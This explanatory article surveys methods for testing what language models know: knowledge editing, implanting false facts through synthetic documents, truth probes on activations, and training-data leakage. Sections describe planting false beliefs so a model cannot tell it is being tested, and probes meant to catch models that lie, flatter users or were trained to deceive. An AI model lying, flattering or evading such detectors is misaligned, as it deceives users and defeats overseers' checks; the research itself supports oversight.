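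RippleEdits, another benchmark, tests both the consequences of an edit and whether other facts about the same subject survive. Singh made the same 100 edits to Qwen2.5 7B with several methods and scored what the model wrote:

| Method | Consequences correct | Other facts preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| ROME | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 45.3% | 40.8% |

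ROME looks far more precise on CounterFact, where its neighbourhood score on the same model is 94.9%. On RippleEdits, the edited model can no longer answer most of the questions about the subject that it could answer before. Giving the model the new fact in the prompt works much better in both columns, but this doesn't change its parametric knowledge, and the model would presumably return to its old answer once the fact was removed from the prompt.

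### Implanting false facts with synthetic documents

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to treat a false fact as true, for example to keep it from detecting that it is being tested. One way is to train it on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with knowledge editing and prompting. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false facts, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each.

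One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking about it directly, Slocum and colleagues had the models write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that has absorbed the false temperature should use it in all three tasks. Models trained on the documents generally did, as did models that were only given a persuasive prompt. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it changes one short statement at a time, while these facts came with several paragraphs of background that the researchers had to break up into separate edits.

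The researchers challenged models that they had trained or prompted to believe a false claim. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while trained models usually defended it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text about it, so whether it "believes" the law depends on the test.

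Some of the false facts denied surprising real events that happened after the model's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. These denials were plausible, so the model often agreed with them even before the intervention. As with CounterFact, readers need the score before the intervention to interpret the score after it.

Training on documents doesn't always affect behaviour so widely. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the model's attitude in directly related answers, but not its behaviour in other tasks. The difference may be because they concerned contested social issues rather than simple facts like an oven temperature.

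Training a model separately on each fact also takes a lot of compute. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a marked statement of the fact before each document. They wanted the model to believe any new fact placed in the same position. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts it hadn't trained on, the model succeeded 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000. However, the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and success rates were lower on two public datasets.

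This model gave way under pressure more easily than models trained on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger trained it further, rewarding it for acting on the fact without naming the source, and it then referred to the prompt less. They warn that this makes the success rate less trustworthy, because the reward measured nearly the same thing.

The shared model's one clear advantage was that it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while models trained on a single false fact became worse at this. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented substance called orrenite. Three standard tests of general ability would not have revealed the damage, because all the models did about as well on them as the original.

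## Truth probes on a model's internal states

The tests described so far mostly use what a model writes or the probabilities it gives to text. A truth probe uses the model's activations instead. If the probe can separate true claims from false ones using only those activations, the model has computed something related to truth, regardless of how it would answer.

The tester feeds the model many true and false statements, one at a time. Each layer of the model represents each token as a list of numbers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in each). The tester picks a layer and records the list for the last token, often the full stop. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's list can reflect the whole statement. The tester then trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict from this list alone whether the statement is true. Finally,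 the tester tries the probe on statements about other subjects, because a probe trained only on statements about cities might have learned something specific to cities.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on five topics and tested it on a sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B. The Llama 2 results ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results slightly overstates the probe's accuracy, but even the worst layers averaged 64% and 71%, respectively. The same kind of classifier was only 54% accurate on BERT's representations of the sentences, so the wording alone seems to reveal little about whether a sentence is true.

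Azaria and Mitchell suggest that keeping track of truth helps a model predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text may well call this an old misconception. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea by training a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model quickly memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions.

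### Datasets made by swapping table rows

Most of Azaria and Mitchell's 6,084 statements come from tables, and the false ones among these are object swaps. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" becomes "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", with the number taken from another element's row. They used the same method for statements about cities, inventions, animals and companies. For the sixth topic, ChatGPT wrote well-known scientific facts and their opposites, and they dropped 48 that at least one of two human checkers questioned.

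In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose their facts more strictly. They used only cities with more than 500,000 people and excluded city-states and cities that share a name. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" wouldn't mostly be true. As with the French speakers in the earlier example, this reduces the imbalance but doesn't quite remove it. For a second dataset, they paired half of a list of Spanish words with the right English translation and the other half with a random wrong one. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then deleted the ambiguous items. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) combined statements from both sources into six topics, including inventors and element symbols, and added negated versions.

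Random swaps produce falsehoods that are easy to spot, such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) criticises such datasets as unrealistic and selects more plausible falsehoods from the tables. A probe's accuracy, like a model's verdicts, depends on which falsehoods are used.

### Three ways to find a truth direction

The simplest probe gives each number in the list a weight and adds up the results. Let $h$ be the list of activations for a statement and $\mu$ the average list over all training statements. A logistic probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

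$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma\big(w^{T}(h-\mu)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction.

Marks and Tegmark propose a probe that needs no such fitting. It takes the average activations of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and of the false ones, $\mu^-$, and uses the difference as the direction:

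$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad p(\text{true}\mid x)=\sigma(\theta^{T}x)$$

Here $x$ is the centred list, $h-\mu$. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they correct for the way the activations vary within each group. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of that variation, the corrected probe is

$$p(\text{true}\mid x)=\sigma(\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x)$$

Suppose that a model has only two activations and that four statements give these centred values:

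| Statement | Activations | Score with $\theta$ | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 1 | (7, 2) | 42 | 9 |
| True 2 | (−1, −2) | −6 | 1 |
| False 1 | (−1, 4) | −6 | −7 |
| False 2 | (−5, −4) | −30 | −3 |

The true statements average (3, 0) and the false ones (−3, 0), so $\theta$ is (6, 0). A positive score means "true", so this probe gets the second true statement wrong. Within each group, the two activations rise and fall together, perhaps because they both also respond to the topic. The covariance matrix is

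$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}10&8\\8&10\end{pmatrix}$$

and the corrected direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, is (5/3, −4/3). The negative weight on the second activation cancels most of the shared variation, and all four statements now get the right sign. But only (6, 0) is the actual difference between the average false statement and the average true one, which matters when a researcher wants to change the model's behaviour instead of just reading its state.

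The third method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, doesn't need labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, answer each question both "Yes" and "No" and record the activations for each version. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is present. The probe then gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises the average of

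$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as those of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and with 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.05 again, so CCS can divide the statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues score whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy, so the score can't fall below 50%.

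CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained on labels. Its accuracy was lower, at 61.7%, on GPT-J, the only one of the models built like today's chat models.

The main weakness of CCS is that many things besides truth satisfy its loss. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS probes on simple statements and their negations, using a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one, so the probe had mostly learned to detect "not", even after the mean activations had been subtracted. Levinstein and Herrmann also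 point out that "true and commonly believed" passes the consistency test as well as "true" does, since its probability and that of its opposite add up to 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also warns that CCS may pick up a prominent feature other than truth.

A more complicated classifier doesn't necessarily help. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds and found that logistic regression and a similar linear method were the most accurate, ahead of a neural network.

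### Truth or probability?

True statements are usually more probable than false ones, so a probe that seems to follow truth may be following probability. Negated statements can separate the two:

| Statement | True? | Probable? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| The city of Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

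"The city of Paris is not in France" counts as probable here because, after "The city of Paris is not in", a model still ranks France as the most likely country to come next. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log-probability that Llama 2 70B gives it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negations. A probe trained on only the first two rows of the table could follow either truth or probability, but one that is right on all four rows can't be following probability alone.

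Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on a dataset with no facts in it, only ordinary text whose last token is either the most probable one or the 100th most probable. If truth probes only detected probable text, a probe trained on this dataset should also separate true statements from false ones. It did for the Spanish translations, but it was less accurate than chance on some other datasets, especially those in which true statements are improbable. Probes trained on facts generalised much better. With the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and their opposites were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations.

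These controls don't separate truth from common belief, because common beliefs about facts like Paris's location are also true. Misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA would separate the two, although a probe could detect artifacts in that dataset's wording instead of truth.

### What happens when a probe meets "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with LLaMA and then tested the probes on negated statements, about half of which were true. The table gives the percentage the probes got right. For the columns marked "after more training", the training data also included the original statements and some negations from the other topic.

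| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated | Negated, after more training | Companies | Negated | Negated, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

An accuracy of 37% is more informative than 50% would be, because it means the probes tended to get negated statements backwards. They may have learned something like how closely "Paris" and "France" are associated, which adding "not" doesn't change. The results after more training are weaker evidence against probes, because only about 3% of the training statements (550 of roughly 16,600) were negated when the test was on negated facts. A probe could fit the training data well even if it fit the negated statements poorly.

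Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two directions instead of one. Along the general truth direction, $t_G$, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they are negated. Along the polarity-dependent direction, $t_P$, the sides are reversed for negated statements. If $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, truth shifts the activations by

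$$\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Suppose that $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2):

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the affirmative statements has the direction (2, 4). It gives the true negated statement a score of 2 − 8 = −6 and the false one a score of 6, so it gets both wrong. If $t_P$ were (0, 1), both scores would be 0 and the probe couldn't tell the two statements apart. But training on all four statements gives the direction (2, 0), which classifies them all correctly. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies, according to the summary of *Truth is Universal*.

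Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between these directions changes as a statement passes through the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The probes got the negated versions almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10, with an AUC near 0, but got them right in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing rather than a fixed property of the model. Depth can't fully explain the earlier failures, though, because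 Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers near the end of their model.

Whether a probe works on negated statements also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B and all six with its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues therefore blame the weaker models, not the probes, for the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann reported.

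Bao and colleagues count any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so succeeding in six out of six cases doesn't mean the probes were accurate. They also used only one layer per model, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 12, where the general direction isn't yet dominant. A later layer might have worked for more topics.

### Text unlike the training data

Haller and colleagues found that their retrained probes did worse on garbled and translated statements. They used perplexity to estimate how far the statements were from typical training text, and measured how quickly the probes' AUC fell as perplexity rose.

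Haller and colleagues found that the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell on all four datasets they tested, and about as steeply for questions the model could answer as for the full set. The size of the effect is less certain, because for the same model and kind of probe they report a slope of −1.76 on MMLU in one comparison and −0.53 in another. The decline also varied greatly between models. Llama 3.1 70B had one of the steepest, with a slope of −1.53 on the simple true-false statements, while Gemma 3 4B had a slope of only −0.07.

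Perplexity doesn't explain everything either. Translation into French and Spanish barely changed perplexity but lowered the AUC more than such a small change would predict. Unfamiliarity with the exact string can't easily explain that, although errors by the translation program might.

Negation barely changed the AUC when the probe was retrained. Haller and colleagues take this as evidence that negation is a problem for the trained probe, not for the model's representations. This evidence is weaker than it looks because when every statement in a dataset is negated, the improbable ones tend to be true, so a new probe can succeed by treating weak rather than strong association as a sign of truth. A fairer test would train one probe on affirmative and negated statements together.

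### From simple statements to questions and lies

Bao and colleagues also applied probes trained on simple statements to questions with proposed answers. On MMLU, these probes generally had a higher AUC than probes trained on MMLU itself. On TriviaQA, 55.3% of the answers sampled from Llama 3.1 8B were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. It follows that about 20% of the answers it rejected were right and that it rejected about 35% of all the wrong ones, which makes it a useful but weak filter.

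The probes also worked when the right answer depended on a supplied text. This is useful for checking summaries, but a high score may therefore show agreement with the text rather than with the facts.

Probes do much worse when a model has to compute something. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUC of 0.57 on these statements, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version. The wording around a statement also matters. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, they found truth directions almost at right angles to the ones they had found without it.

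Much of the work from 2026 tests whether probes can detect lies, which is harder because the model may be following an instruction or playing a role. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth but missed lies told to please the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tried did not reliably flag the falsehoods.

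In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they appeared to believe. Probes that had worked on ordinary prompted lies did much worse on these models. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies one cause of such failures. If the truth and the answer the model has been told to give always match in a probe's training examples, the probe can learn to track the prescribed answer instead of the truth. It then fails when the two differ, even though another linear classifier could still recover the truth from the same activations.

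### Decoding information and using it

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate information from a model's activations even though the model doesn't use that information.

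Researchers can test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's answers change. Unlike knowledge editing, this leaves the model's weights unchanged. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 two Spanish translations labeled true or false and a third to judge. As the model processed the third, they added the probe's truth direction to its activations near the end of the sentence if the translation was false, and subtracted it if the translation was true.

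They measured the result using the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Let $D^+$ be the average difference for true statements, $D^-$ the average for false ones and $D^-_*$ the average for false ones after the change. The effect is

$$\frac{D^-_*-D^-}{D^+-D^-}$$

Suppose that the difference is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and that the change raises the second figure to 0.5. The effect is then 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. A value of 0 means that nothing happened, and 1 means that the model treated the false statements just like true ones. These are some of the results:

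| Training data and method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
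| Probable text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The logistic and difference-of-means probes classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model the difference-of-means direction changed the answers far more. The example with two activations suggests why. The direction (5/3, −4/3) classifies better because it cancels an unrelated feature, but moving a false statement along it also changes the second activation, which has the same average for true and false statements. Adding (6, 0), the difference of means, moves the average false statement exactly to the average true one.

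The last row of the table shows that a direction learned from probable and improbable text, without any facts, also made the models accept many false translations. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish dataset, so this experiment can't fully separate them. Repeating it with negated translations would be a better test. The experiment also only shows that the direction affects a model's verdict when the model is prompted for one. The model may not use the same information when it writes freely.

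A probe can fail even when the model has the knowledge, because the information may be in another layer, at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at the last token.

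## Leakage from the source corpora

A model may prefer a true sentence to its false version only because it read the true one during training. Testers can rarely check this, since most developers don't publish their training data. FACTOR's sentence about Donne, a judge who became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, could have entered a model's training data in three ways.

The training data may contain that exact sentence, which is source leakage. It may also contain the published test, including the false version with 1987 and a label showing which version is true, which is test leakage. Either kind lets a model pass without being able to use the fact anywhere else. The training data may instead contain the fact in other words, for example in a list of Nauru's chief justices. Models acquire knowledge this way, so a test of knowledge should reward a model for learning the fact from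 them.

### How a remembered sentence raises the score

A model that has memorised a sentence assigns a high probability to each word in turn. The false version is the same up to the altered word, where the model still assigns a high probability to the original. It might give "1985" a probability of 0.95 and "1987" 0.001 (invented numbers), yet answer no better than chance when asked when Donne took the job.

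*LogitTrace* (2025) defines a memorised text as one that is highly likely under a model in some context and more likely than plausible alternatives by some margin. The second condition is close to FACTOR's criterion for a correct answer, so a FACTOR score can't be used to distinguish knowledge of a fact from memory of a string.

FACTOR also gives the model the opening of the document, which is a strong cue for recalling a memorized text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same web text, but one model in each pair was also trained on up to 256 copies each of planted passages, including invented biographies. After 16 copies, a model with 8 billion parameters could supply a missing detail, such as the person's university, almost every time if the prompt repeated the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the name.

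Suppose that a model has memorised 20% of the source sentences in a test, always prefers those to the false versions, and scores 55% on the rest. Its reported score is

$$0.20\times1+0.80\times0.55=0.64$$

More generally, if $m$ is the memorised share and $s$ the score on the other items, the reported score is $m+(1-m)s$.

Memorisation added 9 points here only if the model would also have scored 55% on the memorised sentences without having seen them. It may have scored higher, because websites probably copy sentences about famous subjects more often than other sentences. If it would have got 90% of the memorised sentences right anyway, its overall score without memorisation would be 62%, and memorisation would have added 2 points.

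### Planting invented facts during training

Models also learn facts from exact copies, so source leakage and ordinary learning overlap. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, using facts that no model could have seen before. They had GPT-4 write passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed training OLMo, an open model, from saved intermediate versions and added the passages to its ordinary training data.

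Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different words, and some appeared only once. The researchers tracked the probability of a key phrase in three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and one that combined information from several sentences.

Each exposure raised the probability of the key phrase, which then fell until the next exposure. The rise was largest for copied sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations. When the model had seen the passage in varied wording, the gap between copied and paraphrased sentences almost disappeared. This supports rewording as a check, because a model that learned a fact from varied sources should do almost as well when the tester rewords it.

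Identical repeats produced larger gains at first, but the model also forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the gains from the two kinds of repetition were similar. To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculate $R$, the share of the gain that remains. Between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$ after the last peak, it changes by about

$$\Delta R\approx-a\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

A larger $a$ therefore means faster forgetting. The table gives $a$ for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at three stages of training.

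| Tokens seen before the experiment | Passage repeated: copied | Paraphrased | Combined | Passage reworded: copied | Paraphrased | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that varied wording tends to slow forgetting. This holds at the first two stages, but at the last one the forgetting rate is the same for paraphrases and higher for combinations. The experiment also tracked only the true phrase, so it doesn't show how often that phrase would have beaten a false one.

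Forgetting also limits source leakage. In *Hubble*, when the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of a model's training, they were no longer memorised at the end. Memorisation was also weaker when the same texts made up a smaller part of the training data. A sentence that appeared once, early in a large model's training, may give it little advantage.

### What FACTOR's precautions protect

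Muhlgay and colleagues tried to prevent source leakage by using documents that their models hadn't trained on. The Wikipedia items come from the validation split of the Pile, the part of this large public collection of training text that developers hold back to measure progress. The GPT-Neo and OPT models had trained only on the Pile's training split, and the GPT-2 models hadn't trained on Wikipedia. The news articles date from after 1 October 2021 and the question-and-answer pairs in the third set from 2023, so none of these models could have trained on them.

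A model can still see the facts from a held-out Wikipedia page during training, because related articles often share them. This is acceptable in a knowledge test, since a model needs some chance to learn the facts. It would be more of a problem if other websites had copied the exact sentences and those copies were in the training split.

These precautions also protect only the models that Muhlgay and colleagues tested. A developer who downloads Wikipedia again gets the held-out pages too. The news articles come from RefinedWeb, a collection built to train the Falcon models, so a tester who runs the news set on Falcon may be testing it on its own training data. A cut-off date of October 2021 doesn't prevent leakage into a model trained in 2024, so some of the later models' gains may come from memorized test sentences.

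### Newer sources and private tests

A tester can rebuild the test from documents newer than the model's training data. This prevents both source leakage and test leakage, but it also means the model can't have learned facts about the new events. If the model still scores above chance, it must be inferring the answer from the opening or from what is generally plausible.

Such inference seems able to raise scores substantially, since the 2023 models scored well above chance on FACTOR's news set. Scores on new events are therefore more useful as a baseline for inference than as a measure of stored knowledge.

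Testing stored knowledge requires new wording about old facts. FACTOR's third set comes closest. Its expert-curated questions and answers date from 2023 but cover subjects such as medicine and law, where much of the content is probably older. But the set has only 236 items, so a score of 56% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points.

Keeping a test private prevents test leakage as long as nobody copies it, but testing a commercial model normally requires sending the questions to the company that runs it. Keeping it private doesn't prevent source leakage, because the source corpus is usually public. Outsiders also can't check a private test for mistakes, such as "false" claims that are true.

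### Rewording both versions

Rewording a sentence removes most of the advantage a model gets from having memorized it. The tester should reword the true sentence first and then swap in the false detail, so that the two versions still differ in only that detail. For example, the true version might become "In 1985, once his term was over, Donne took up the post of Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu", and the false version would change only the year.

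A language model that rewords thousands of sentences will sometimes change a fact, so someone has to check the true versions as well as the false ones. The models being tested may also do worse on unfamiliar wording in general, as truth probes do, so a lower score after rewording doesn't prove that they had memorised the original sentences.

The tester can estimate the general effect of rewording by also rewording sentences too new for the model to have memorised. Suppose rewording lowers a model's score from 64% to 56% on old sentences and from 50% to 47% on new ones. About 3 of the 8 points lost on the old sentences then come from the new wording itself, and the other 5 from losing the memorised wording. This assumes that awkward wording harms recall and inference from context equally, which may not be true.

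### Encyclo-K and questions made on demand

A program can also assemble new questions for every test. *Encyclo-K* does this with statements from 62 university textbooks in 11 disciplines. The researchers took screenshots of passages, and a vision model, instructed to keep the original wording where possible, turned them into 21,525 true statements. The statements average 334 tokens.

DeepSeek-R1 then wrote 21,494 false versions. Its prompt lists six suggested kinds of error: swapping concepts, reversing causes, altering details, shifting dates, leaving gaps in the logic, and making a claim broader or narrower. The mistakes are meant to be hard enough that even outstanding students have to think carefully to find them. One true statement solves the equation $Ax=b$ by multiplying both sides by the inverse of $A$. The false version multiplies only the left side and concludes that $x=b$. A model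 can catch this by checking the algebra, without remembering the textbook.

A program makes each question by drawing eight to ten statements and offering four to eight options, each naming a combination such as "I, II, VIII". The model has to choose the combination of true statements, or sometimes of false ones. The standard set has 5,038 questions, averaging about 3,100 tokens each.

| Model | Single statements judged correctly | Full questions answered correctly |
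|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | not reported | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.1% | 25.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | about 18% |

Of the more than 50 models tested in the paper, Llama 3.2 1B scored lowest, at 9.7%. This is below chance, presumably because many of its replies contained no usable answer.

Much of the drop from single statements to full questions is arithmetic, although the paper attributes it to the difficulty of understanding several statements together. A model that judges 69% of statements correctly would get all nine statements in a question right only about 4% of the time if its errors were independent. It scores higher than that because the options rule out most combinations. The scores also depend on more than knowledge. Letting Qwen3 32B reason before answering raised its score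 from 27.8% to 37.3%. The same model was right 44.9% of the time when the correct answer was option D but only 23.4% when it was option A, although the paper reports no position bias.

To test the on-demand design, the researchers generated five sets of questions and ran three models on each. DeepSeek-R1 always scored highest, at 46.3% to 48.8%, followed by Qwen3 32B at 36.3% to 38.3% and Qwen2.5 32B at 23.4% to 26.6%. The researchers conclude that there are too many possible combinations for a model to memorise.

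The stable scores show that the five sets are about equally hard, but they don't support that conclusion, because nobody had trained the models on one set before testing them on another. Each statement is always true or always false, so a model that had learned the labels of all 43,019 statements could answer any question made from them without memorising the combinations. The whole pool is only about 14 million tokens long, whereas the planted texts in *Hubble* came to 80 million, counting repeats.

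The design protects against a model that has memorised the answers to particular questions. To protect against leakage of the pool, the program would also have to write new false versions each time and reword the true ones, which stay close to the textbooks. Training a model on the labelled statements and testing it on new combinations would show how serious the problem is.

### Detecting and correcting test leakage

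The clearest evidence about test leakage comes from researchers who deliberately plant tests in training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work that distinguished memorizing test items from using them to score higher. Models made more use of the items when the models were larger or the items were repeated more often. In *Hubble*, a single copy of a question with its answer was enough to raise accuracy on three of the planted tests.

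Test leakage has a less obvious effect on a likelihood comparison. A training set that includes FACTOR's file contains the three false completions as well as the true one, so the model may assign all four a higher probability, and its score could even fall. If the model is asked for true-or-false verdicts, leakage should raise its score as long as the file includes the labels.

One way to detect leakage is to compare the original items with altered ones. WinoGrande, one of the tests planted in *Hubble*, contains pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. For instance, if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" is the trophy, but if "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase. Wei and colleagues found that models did worse on sentences whose partners had been planted than on sentences unrelated to anything planted. The models had evidently learned the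 planted sentence's answer and gave it for the partner too, where it was wrong.

The facts in the source statements are fixed, but a tester can write new false versions of those statements. A model that has memorised the published labels should reject the published falsehoods more often than the new ones, if the two sets are equally hard.

Another approach looks for signs that a text is unusually familiar to the model, such as a lack of surprising words. This works only for heavy leakage. The best of four such detectors separated planted exam questions from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.58 when each question was planted once, 0.73 when it was planted four times and 0.94 when it was planted 16 times.

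Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately plant a few test items in a known number of copies. These items show how a detector's score relates to the chance that the model has seen an item. The researchers combine this chance, $P$, with an estimate $C$ from another model of how likely the tested model would have been to answer correctly without leakage. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the item counts as

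$$P\,C+(1-P)\,y$$

A right answer with $P=0.9$ and $C=0.4$ therefore counts as 0.46 instead of 1.

They tried this on simulated tests of 500 questions from the MMLU exam, with 30% of the questions planted. The table shows the typical error in the final score, in percentage points. The last two columns cover heavy leakage that affected only easy questions or only hard ones.

| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy questions | Hard questions |
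|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Give less weight to items the model has probably seen | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Replace every answer with $C$ | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combine both, as in the formula | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

Light leakage did little harm, so it matters less that detectors miss it. When the leaked questions were hard, the uncorrected score was off by 29.2 points out of a possible 30, because leakage let the model answer almost all of them correctly. When they were easy, the model would have answered them correctly anyway, and every correction increased the error. A developer who doesn't know which questions leaked could therefore make the score less accurate by correcting it.

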